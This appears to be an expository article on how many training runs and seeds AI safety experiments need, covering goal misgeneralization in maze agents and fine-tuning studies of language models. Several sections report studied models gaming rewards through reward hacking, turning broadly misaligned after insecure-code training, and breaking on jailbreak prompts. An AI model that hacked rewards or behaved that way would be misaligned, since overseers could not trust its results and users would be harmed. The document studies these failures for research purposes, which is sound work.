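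The researchers also adjusted the game before they got this result. In an Alignment Forum discussion involving Kaufmann, a team member recalled changing the set-up "quite a bit". At first the agent learned to run away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster than the agent. The adjustments don't weaken the demonstration, but they mean the final game can't show how common the failure is in unadjusted games.

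In the tree-chopping game, the agent learned while acting in 256 copies of the environment at once. It cut down every tree in most of them before it learned to chop sustainably. All the copies shared one learner, so they count as one run. Shah and colleagues report that the agent also cut down every tree in other experiments, where trees could not grow back once all were gone. Those experiments are better evidence that the result repeats than the 256 copies are.

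One of their examples used an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. They paired it with a guide that always used a wrong order, and the agent followed the guide and kept losing points. The example shows that a training procedure designed for another purpose can produce goal misgeneralization, but one agent isn't enough to show how often this happens.

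### Adversarial and random choice of training levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons of training methods. In each environment, a mouse navigates a maze, and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. The proxy goal in Cheese in the Corner is to go to the corner where the cheese usually is. In Cheese on a Dish, it is to go to a dish that usually holds the cheese, and in their version of Keys and Chests, it is to collect more keys than the mouse needs.

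The standard method, domain randomization, draws training levels at random. The two alternatives, PLR and ACCEL, keep a store of 4,096 levels and prioritize those with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. PLR can replay only levels it has already drawn, while ACCEL also makes edited copies of them. The researchers paired each alternative with two estimates of regret, one that computes the best possible return exactly and one that uses the highest return seen on that level so far.

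Their first theorem shows why random choice can fail. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training return is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any agent whose average return is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at this one. The theorem shows that a run can end this way but doesn't give the share of runs that will.

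The second theorem covers training that minimizes worst-case regret over all possible levels. Any agent within ε of the optimum for that objective, whatever its seed, is also within ε of the best possible return on any levels from the same set that it meets later. But a run may not get that close to the optimum, and some of the methods failed to do so in the experiments, so researchers still need to count runs.

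In testing, each agent ran on 256 distinguishing levels for 512 steps each. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, which allows at least four episodes per level and more than 1,000 per agent. The graphs show the mean over seeds, with a shaded band of one standard error. The seed is the right unit because the band then reflects variation between training runs. The number of runs differs a good deal between environments.

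| Environment | Runs per condition | Smallest possible two-sided p-value at one value of α | Standard errors on each side for a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 8 | 0.0002 | 2.4 |
| Cheese on a Dish | 3 | 0.10 | 4.3 |
| Keys and Chests | 5 | 0.008 | 2.8 |

The last column assumes roughly normal returns. With three runs, a band of one standard error on each side contains the true mean only about 58% of the time, and readers who treat a gap between two such bands as proof of a difference will often be wrong.

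Testing five methods at 11 values of α required 440 agents in Cheese in the Corner alone, but only eight for each method at each value. Random choice led to goal misgeneralization until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. All four adversarial combinations avoided it at 1%, where they had 32 runs in total, compared with eight for random choice. The most advanced combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three environments at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%.

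In Cheese on a Dish, three runs per method are too few to give a significant result at any one value of α, but combining several values can give one. If every ACCEL agent outscored every agent from random choice at three values of α, an exact test that shuffles runs only within each value would give p = 2/8,000, or 0.00025. The published means don't show whether this happened. Still, a large gap that recurs at several values of α is much stronger evidence than a large gap at one.

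Finer rankings are less certain because one or two runs may make two adversarial methods appear to fail at different values of α. With 44 comparisons against random choice in each environment, a Bonferroni correction would require p < 0.0011, which is achievable with eight runs per condition but not with five.

In Keys and Chests, however, random choice did better than ACCEL when ACCEL used the rougher estimate of regret. The researchers think this happened because an agent rarely earns a high return by chance when chests are scarce, so the estimate understates what the agent could have earned. A version of ACCEL with a different editing rule did just as badly with the same estimate. With this second set of five runs, the failure probably wasn't just bad luck with seeds, but the proposed cause is still a hypothesis.

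In another experiment, with five runs per condition, agents trained on the levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret performed poorly even on non-distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the stored levels were unsolvable for most values of α. The agents lacked competence, so it would be a mistake to count them as pursuing a proxy goal.

### What a mean and standard error can hide

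Near the value of α at which a method starts to fail, the mean return is near the middle of the scale. The agents might all be mediocre, or some might pursue the cheese and others the proxy. The table shows five invented sets of eight agents, with the percentage of distinguishing levels in which each agent reaches the cheese. Every set has a mean of 50%.

| Results of the eight agents (%) | Standard error (points) |
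|---|---|
| 43, 45, 47, 49, 51, 53, 55, 57 | 1.7 |
| 10, 22, 33, 44, 56, 67, 78, 90 | 9.8 |
| 5, 5, 65, 65, 65, 65, 65, 65 | 9.8 |
| 24, 24, 24, 24, 76, 76, 76, 76 | 9.8 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 98, 98, 98, 98 | 18.1 |

The standard error contains some information about the split. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard deviation, which is tiny in the first set and close to the largest possible value in the last, so a reader could use the graph to distinguish those two. The three sets in between have the same mean and standard error, but one has no groups, one has two bad agents out of eight, and one is divided into two equal groups. A developer who plans to retrain until a good agent appears would want to know which of these three patterns the runs follow.

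A mean near either end of the scale limits how much individual runs can vary. If eight agents average 5%, their results add up to 40%, so none can exceed 40%. Similarly, if eight agents average 95%, none can be below 60%. When one method is near the floor and another is near the ceiling, the means alone show that nearly all the runs agree. The largest differences between random and adversarial choice are therefore convincing without the individual results, although a middling mean is not.

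Abdel Sadek and colleagues also mapped where the agents succeed. They took one wall layout, put the cheese in each of 122 positions and coloured each position by the agent's average return. With better methods or a larger α, the agent could handle more positions. Some maps show isolated "blind spots" where the agent fails. A middling score can therefore come from succeeding in some levels and failing in others, rather than from a weak preference everywhere.

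Each map comes from the first of the eight seeds. The trend across maps is fairly well supported, because there is a separate agent for every method and every α. But a blind spot on one map may be specific to that agent. If the other seven agents trained in the same way fail at the same position, the training method probably causes the weakness. If their blind spots are in different places, deploying several agents together might help. Mapping all eight seeds would distinguish these cases without further training.

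A plot with one dot per agent at each α would reveal most splits. Plotting each agent's return on the intended goal against its return on the proxy would be better still, because agents that pursue the cheese, agents that pursue the proxy and agents that do neither would fall in different corners. The researchers report both returns, but as separate averages over seeds, and middling averages on both could come from agents that mix the two goals or from two groups that each pursue one.

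*Colour versus shape goal misgeneralization in reinforcement*, a post on the maze replication, plots each of 100 agents as a dot showing its preference and capability. In the green-line test, Agent-3016 and Agent-3472 are both fully capable but prefer different objects, so the average of their results would look like that of an agent with no preference.

Averages over time can mislead in the same way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued training in Cheese on a Dish for up to 1.5 billion steps, with three seeds per condition. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agents trained by random choice gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. If the average of three runs rises gradually, each agent might have improved slowly, or the agents might have switched goals abruptly at different times. The researchers tested the agents every 100 million steps, so plotting each run separately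 would probably show which happened.

### Other remedies

Some remedies leave training unchanged. Nguyen, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied whether an agent can avoid goal misgeneralization by asking a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Agents trained from different seeds may differ in how well they recognize such situations, so a benefit measured on one agent may not carry over to another.

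In his 2023 master's thesis, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite, Giulio Starace instead described the task to the agent in natural language, to shift its inductive bias towards the intended goal. Such a remedy may change only how likely an agent is to learn each goal in a given training run, so comparing one agent with another might not show its effect, however many episodes each one plays.

### Effects that recur across studies

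It is well established that agents in these games tend to learn a proxy when no training level distinguishes it from the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found this in CoinRun and in mazes, and the CoinRun agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got the coin only slightly more often than a random right-moving policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote new versions of three of the games and trained 16 agents on randomly chosen levels, none of them distinguishing, and the failure recurred in all three. Errors in one team's code or an unlucky set of seeds can't easily explain all these results.

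The benefit of more varied training has similar support. It appeared with randomly placed coins, larger cheese regions, longer episodes and more levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Some of these experiments may have had only one agent per condition, but the effects all went in the same direction and were mostly large. Many runs support choosing levels adversarially, but they come from one research team and three related mazes.

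It is still unclear how much variety is enough. Random choice needed about 10% distinguishing levels in two of the mazes and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish, compared with the 2% reported for CoinRun. The amount needed also depends on how the input is encoded. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once, to make the proxy easier to learn. When they encoded the dish once, all the methods were fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels.

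The thresholds are also hard to measure with so few runs. Suppose four of eight agents adopt the proxy at some value of α. The 95% confidence interval for the adoption rate is 16% to 84%, so the value at which half of all runs fail could be well above or below this one. A developer who needs nearly every run to succeed would have to set α well above the apparent threshold, then train many more than eight agents to check.

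## Fine-tuning runs that share one pretrained language model

Pretraining on a huge collection of text produces a base language model, and fine-tuning then shapes how that model behaves. Pretraining takes most of the compute, so researchers usually take one pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning. All their runs start from the same weights and inherit whatever tendencies that one pretraining run produced. The spread between these runs shows how much the results of fine-tuning vary for that pretrained model, but not how the same fine-tuning would affect another one.

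Suppose an experiment uses P pretrained models, each from its own pretraining run, and fine-tunes each of them F times. Let V_base be the variance between pretrained models and V_ft the variance between fine-tuning runs that start from the same one. If the test is long enough for sampling noise to be negligible, the variance of an arm's average is:

V_base/P + V_ft/(PF)

With a single pretrained model, the whole of V_base remains however large F is, just as extra episodes leave the variance between runs untouched.

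A comparison of two arms fares better if both start from the same pretrained models. A base model that is unusually prone to the proxy raises both arms, so its effect on the difference cancels. But an intervention may work well on one base model and badly on another. If V_effect is the variance between base models in the size of the intervention's effect, the variance of the difference is:

V_effect/P + 2V_ft/(PF)

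An experiment with one base model can't estimate V_effect.

### Twenty-five pretraining runs of BERT

Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 BERT models from different seeds, which let them measure the effect of the pretraining seed directly. On top of each model they trained five small classifiers to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, keeping the pretrained weights frozen. To test for gender bias, they measured how closely each classifier's treatment of 60 occupations followed the real share of women in those occupations.

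Accuracy varied little between pretraining seeds (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation with the occupational statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Training the classifier accounts for some of that range, but the researchers attribute a large part to pretraining. Someone who downloaded only one of the 25 models and trained five classifiers from it could have reported a slight bias or a strong one, depending on which model they chose.

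Sellam and colleagues also tested a remedy by continuing to pretrain each of the 25 models on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). The ranges before and after overlapped, but the correlation was clearly lower in most of the treated models than in their untreated counterparts.

They then pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text to see whether that would help more. The average correlation fell further, to 0.19. A bootstrap that resampled both the models and the occupations gave p = 0.13 for this further improvement. Resampling only the models gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the occupations gave p = 0.053. Leaving out either source of variation would have made a doubtful improvement look much more certain, so a researcher with many pretraining runs still has to allow for the choice of test items.

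### Language models pretrained from different seeds

Newer language models look fairly stable across seeds on ordinary measures. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found that language modelling was largely stable, with some exceptions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel used five of those seeds per size to measure how much the models' next-word predictions differ. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. All but the smaller ones then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster. Seeds may therefore matter less in larger models, although the largest in the study had only 410 million parameters. Two models can also make similar next-word predictions on ordinary text and still behave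 differently in an unusual situation.

The most direct evidence on safety behaviour comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 base models of a billion parameters each, pretrained on 25 data mixtures with three seeds per mixture. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, then tested all 150 models on the same set of more than 3,000 adversarial prompts.

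Per-prompt failure rates had a correlation of 0.984 between two models with the same base, 0.811 between models from different pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.779 when the data also differed. The prompts a model fails on therefore depend much more on its particular pretraining run than on the data mixture.

The data mixture accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These shares are imprecise (the interval for the pretraining run is 16% to 59%), but they illustrate how sharing a base model can make error bars too small. If a researcher keeps the data mixture fixed and repeats the safety training five times on one base model, the variance of the average, estimated from the spread between runs, would be 19/5 = 3.8 in these units. As an estimate for the whole procedure, including pretraining, the average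 has a variance of 32 + 3.8 = 35.8, so the standard error calculated from the spread is about three times too small. Five base models with one run each would give a variance of (32 + 19)/5 = 10.2, which is lower than any number of runs from one base model could give.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, on their own hardware. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models from different seeds are. Publishing a pretraining seed is therefore not enough for others to recreate the model.

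Fine-tuning adds its own variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on harmless instructions, with five seeds for each model and dataset. In the most extreme case, the fine-tuned model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that gap may be due to random sampling when the models generated their answers.

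### Emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralization

Much of the recent work on unintended generalization in language models concerns emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour. In the original finding, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (summarized in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

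The insecure-code experiments differ from goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, where the training reward reinforces the intended goal. Their training examples are bad behaviour, so a model that reproduces them hasn't learned the wrong goal from a correct signal, but the behaviour spreads surprisingly far beyond the training examples. Both failures involve underspecification. In the insecure-code case, "write insecure code when asked for code" and "be harmful everywhere" both fit the training examples. For both failures, the experimenter wants to know how often a training run produces the broad version.

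The choice of test matters as much here as it did for the maze agents. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 22% were misaligned. They used three fine-tuning seeds for most mixtures and six for some, but more seeds would not have revealed the problem if they had asked only the standard questions.

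More runs don't remove a flaw in the training data either. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that a misaligned model seemed to recover after about 40 good examples and then to resist being misaligned again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely vanished and they could misalign the model again. Repeating the original experiment with more seeds would probably have repeated the mistake, because every seed would have trained on the same long answers.

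### Two seeds per model in "Overtrained, Not Misaligned"

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for emergent misalignment in 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two seeds (one model lacks results for the second). Each fine-tuned model completed 240 sentences three times, and another AI model scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured emergent misalignment as the secure-code model's average score minus the insecure-code model's.

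Two of the 12 models showed a significant difference with both seeds. Three more did so with one seed only.

| Model | Difference, seed 100 | Difference, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) |
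| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) |

The p-values come from Welch's t-tests on the scores of the completions. Each test compares the average scores of one insecure-code model and one secure-code model, so it doesn't account for chance variation between training runs. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, seed 100 alone would have weakly suggested that insecure code does harm, while seed 200 alone would have given significant evidence that it helps. The unusual run could just as easily be the secure-code run as the insecure-code run.

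Schreiber and Goldstein call the three models with one significant seed inconsistent, but a model can get that label even if its seeds had the same effect. The p-values for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9 for its two differences. The gap between the seeds is 0.95, with a standard error of about 1.4, so the two seeds may well have had the same effect. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which they classify as showing no emergent misalignment, the gap is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.25. This is much stronger evidence that runs differ, although it is the most striking of 11 such comparisons.

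The labels also don't follow the size of the effect. Averaged over seeds, the difference is 1.8 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and 1.5 for Llama-3.1-70B. Both are larger than the 1.1 for Qwen3-235B, which counts as consistent because its completions were less noisy. Two seeds are too few to estimate the variation for any one model, but pooling the gaps between seeds across all 11 models that have both gives a standard deviation of about half a point for a single difference. That estimate includes noise from the completions and assumes that all the models vary equally, which they probably don't. Still, an effect of 3 or 4 points, as in DeepSeek-V3.1, is hard to attribute to seeds, while an effect of a third of a point could easily be chance.

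The paper's main practical claim is that stopping fine-tuning early prevents emergent misalignment. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that had shown emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found a checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the insecure-coding task without significant misalignment. The exact 95% confidence interval for five out of seven is about 29% to 96%, and even that is too narrow, because the seven combinations aren't fully independent. They come from five models, two of which contribute both of their seeds, and DeepSeek built one of the five, V3.1, from another, V3.1-Base.

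A checkpoint counted as safe if the difference had p ≥ 0.05, which is a weak standard. By that rule, the fully trained DeepSeek-V3.1-Base from seed 100 would be safe with a difference of 1.34 points. The right time to stop can also change with the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, so a developer who chose step 24 from the first run would have stopped too late in the second. Early stopping looks worth checking in every run, but these results don't support a fixed stopping point. It also did worse when the fine-tuning data was reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and none could keep 90% of their task performance while avoiding misalignment.

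Schreiber and Goldstein also found that larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models including GPT-4o. The data points in this analysis are models rather than completions, which is right for a claim about size. They acknowledge that the two largest effects may account for the correlation, and that it may reflect differences between model families rather than size.

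### Misalignment after reward hacking

Reward hacking can also lead to emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported this in 2025 and found that inoculation prompting helps. Jose and Stastny confirmed both findings in their experiment with flawed coding tests. They note that an open replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) had found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

The open replication produced reward hacking in most settings but misalignment less consistently. In the version that taught models about the exploits through synthetic documents, each model had two runs with different seeds. Averaged over several tests, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave misaligned responses 12.8% of the time in one run and 10.0% in the other, and the 32-billion-parameter version did so 6.3% and 5.7% of the time. These averages understate how much the runs differed. On a test that gives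 the model a chance to frame a human colleague, the smaller model's two runs scored 65% and 39%. Two other models never learned the exploits in either run of this version.

The replication tested inoculation prompting by training the 7-billion-parameter model once with each of six instructions. Some of the highest misalignment scores came from runs with inoculation prompts, but with only one run per instruction, the effect of the wording can't be separated from random variation between runs. Misalignment was also low overall in this experiment, so the prompts had little to prevent, and the null result is weak evidence against the method. The two studies could also both be right, since each tested inoculation on a single pretrained model and the effect may differ between models.

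### How many runs recent alignment studies used

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reported that training on documents about misbehaving AI systems makes a model more misaligned, and that documents about well-behaved ones may do the reverse. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this idea in three runs on a model similar in size to o4-mini. One model trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing aligned actions, another trained on the same number about misaligned actions, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training.

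On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models scored in the expected order. On most of the broader chat tests, the model trained on good examples and the one trained on bad examples scored about the same, and on tests of autonomous tasks the averages of all three models did not differ significantly. On one benchmark, the model trained on bad examples scored as better aligned. OpenAI offers a hypothesis about why bad examples sometimes helped but says it has no good explanation. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain it, and one run per condition can't rule that out. Such variation could also explain the null results, since an unlucky run could hide a modest benefit.

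Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, changed only the last stretch of pretraining. They continued pretraining one partly trained billion-parameter model six times, each time on 500 million tokens (pieces of text) from a different source. After identical instruction training, the versions that had finished on safety-related text and on ordinary web text refused harmful requests about equally often. Both then went through the same preference training, which rewards answers that people or AI judges prefer. The web version's refusal rate fell by 32 points and the safety version's by 24.

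That result comes from three seeds for the later stages. The researchers appear to have trained each final stretch only once, so the small spread between seeds (0.9 points) doesn't include variation from the stage they were studying. They also found the same effect in a second family of models, which is more reassuring than extra seeds from the first would have been.

| Study | Starting models | Training runs per condition |
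|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 open models | 2, with one exception |
| Lu and colleagues | 1, with a check on another | 3 |
| Dubiński and colleagues, data mixtures | 2, with a check on another | 3, or 6 for some mixtures |
| Jose and Stastny | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| Chang and colleagues | 75 | 2, or 4 for one data mixture |

Only Chang and colleagues used several pretraining runs of the same procedure, and they could do so because another group had already released the base models.

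### The cost of repeating frontier training

Cost is a good reason not to require 25 training runs of a frontier model. Each of the 25 BERT runs took four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips, and a frontier run takes vastly more. A standard that no developer can meet won't improve anyone's experiments. But the expense of repeating a run doesn't make one run more informative. Researchers have several cheaper options, though each leaves something unmeasured.

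Fine-tuning runs that share one pretrained model can repeat only the late stages of training. That may be enough for a company with one base model, which wants to know whether fine-tuning that model will reliably go well. But V_base and V_effect remain unmeasured, so the answer may not hold for the company's next base model. The repetition also has to start no later than the intervention, or the experiment has only one treated unit. Lu and colleagues found that two models can look alike after one stage and respond differently to the next, so the base model may matter even if different base models behave similarly at the starting point.

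Researchers who use open models can reduce this problem with little extra effort by spreading their runs over several base models. Suppose they can do 12 fine-tuning runs per arm and V_effect is half as large as V_ft. The variance of the measured difference is 0.67 times V_ft if all 12 runs use one base model, and 0.29 times V_ft if three runs use each of four base models. Open models from different developers differ in more than their seeds, so this approach tests a broader claim than repeated pretraining would, and one that is harder to support.

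With smaller models, researchers can repeat everything, including pretraining, but they don't learn whether the result holds at full size. In the insecure-code experiments, only models with more than 200 billion parameters showed significant misalignment on both seeds, so a study confined to small models might have had no failure to prevent. Next-word comparisons by Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that small models may also exaggerate the effect of seeds. However, Chang and colleagues found that sharing a pretraining run mattered about as much at 150 million and 300 million parameters as at 1 billion.

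Another approach is to reinitialize some layers of a pretrained model and train them again, as in the earlier experiments with Qwen models. This produces many different starting points with little compute, but they all share the remaining layers and any tendencies those layers carry, so results could vary less across runs than they would with separately pretrained models. Reinitializing layers also does damage that ordinary pretraining doesn't, which could make the results vary more.

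Several experiments can also share one pretraining run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and included ten experiments that together changed only 1.8% of the data. Five of the ten repeated earlier work on topics such as memorization and data poisoning, and all five reproduced the earlier findings. The researchers also tested for interactions between the experiments in short continuations of pretraining and found them negligible.

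This works well when the treatment applies to separate pieces of data. Bordt and Pawelczyk could compare test questions that had appeared 4 times in training with others that had appeared 144 times, all within one model. But an intervention on a model's goals acts on the whole model, so two of them in one run would probably affect each other. Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained each model size only once, so they couldn't measure variation between pretraining runs. If their run was unusual, that could have affected all ten results.

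Lastly, researchers can limit the claim to the model they tested, which requires no extra training runs. OpenAI does this when it writes that midtraining did not generalize "for this model". That leaves the reliability of the training method entirely open, but for a very expensive model it may be the only claim the evidence can support.
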